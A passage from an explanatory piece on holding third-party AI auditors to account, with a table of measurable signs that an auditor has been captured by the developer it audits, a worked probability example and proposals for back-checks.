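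Official standards may also lag behind the technology. The PCAOB's 2026 procedures still refer to a quality-control standard that the board took over from the accounting profession in 2003. Because of this danger, Brundage and colleagues recommend fixed goals with methods that can change. That gives auditors more room to innovate, but also to choose an easy test.

Auditors should be checked despite these objections. While legislation is pending, Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on audit quality at least quarterly. One measure would be whether two auditors who get the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Developers shouldn't provide most of the money, because they could then put pressure on the people who grade their auditors.

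### Measurable signs of capture

An oversight body can also look for patterns that would be unusual if auditors were independent. Each could have an innocent explanation, so the last column lists something to check before accusing anyone.

| Sign and how to measure it | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings vanish: the share in the lodged draft that is missing from the final report | The developer supplied new evidence, or the auditor had made a mistake | Whether the change log contains evidence for each removal |
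| Developers replace auditors after bad reports: departures within a year of an adverse finding, compared with departures after a clean report | The contract ended, or the auditor lacked a skill | The departing auditor's letter, and whether its successor is more lenient |
| The scope shrinks: the models, claims and hours covered, compared with last year | The developer retired a model, or another auditor took over part of the work | Whether anyone now covers what the audit dropped |
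| Access takes longer: the median number of days per request, and the share still open at the end | A security review, or a busy month before a release | Whether requests for embarrassing records take longest |
| Redactions grow: the share of the report removed, by category | The auditor went deeper and reached more secrets | Whether unfavourable passages lose more text than favourable ones |
| Staff move to the developer: moves within a year of an audit, and each person's role in it | Few organisations employ these specialists | Whether their findings softened after job talks began |

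METR's 2025 review of Anthropic would have shown the first sign, mainly because Anthropic improved its own report in response to criticism. Job moves are also common. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, notes that of its 18 writers and advisers, one later moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the state's emergency services office. They were not auditing anyone, but an oversight body would need this kind of disclosure to count auditors' moves.

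A single warning sign is weak evidence that an audit was captured. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of audits are captured, and that a given sign appears in 60 percent of captured audits and 20 percent of sound ones. Then only 25 percent of audits with that sign are captured. If a second, unrelated sign with the same frequencies also appears, the figure rises to 50 percent. Real signs are often related, though, so a second one may add less. For example, a rushed release can both delay the auditor's access and shrink the audit's scope, even if nobody is trying to influence the auditor.

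Auditors and developers may also learn to avoid the signs. An auditor who knows that the oversight body counts findings that disappear after the draft can leave them out of the draft, and one who trusts the developer may never write them down. The oversight body should therefore also back-check some audits that look normal. When two or more signs appear, it should order a back-check within weeks and keep its suspicions private until it has the results.
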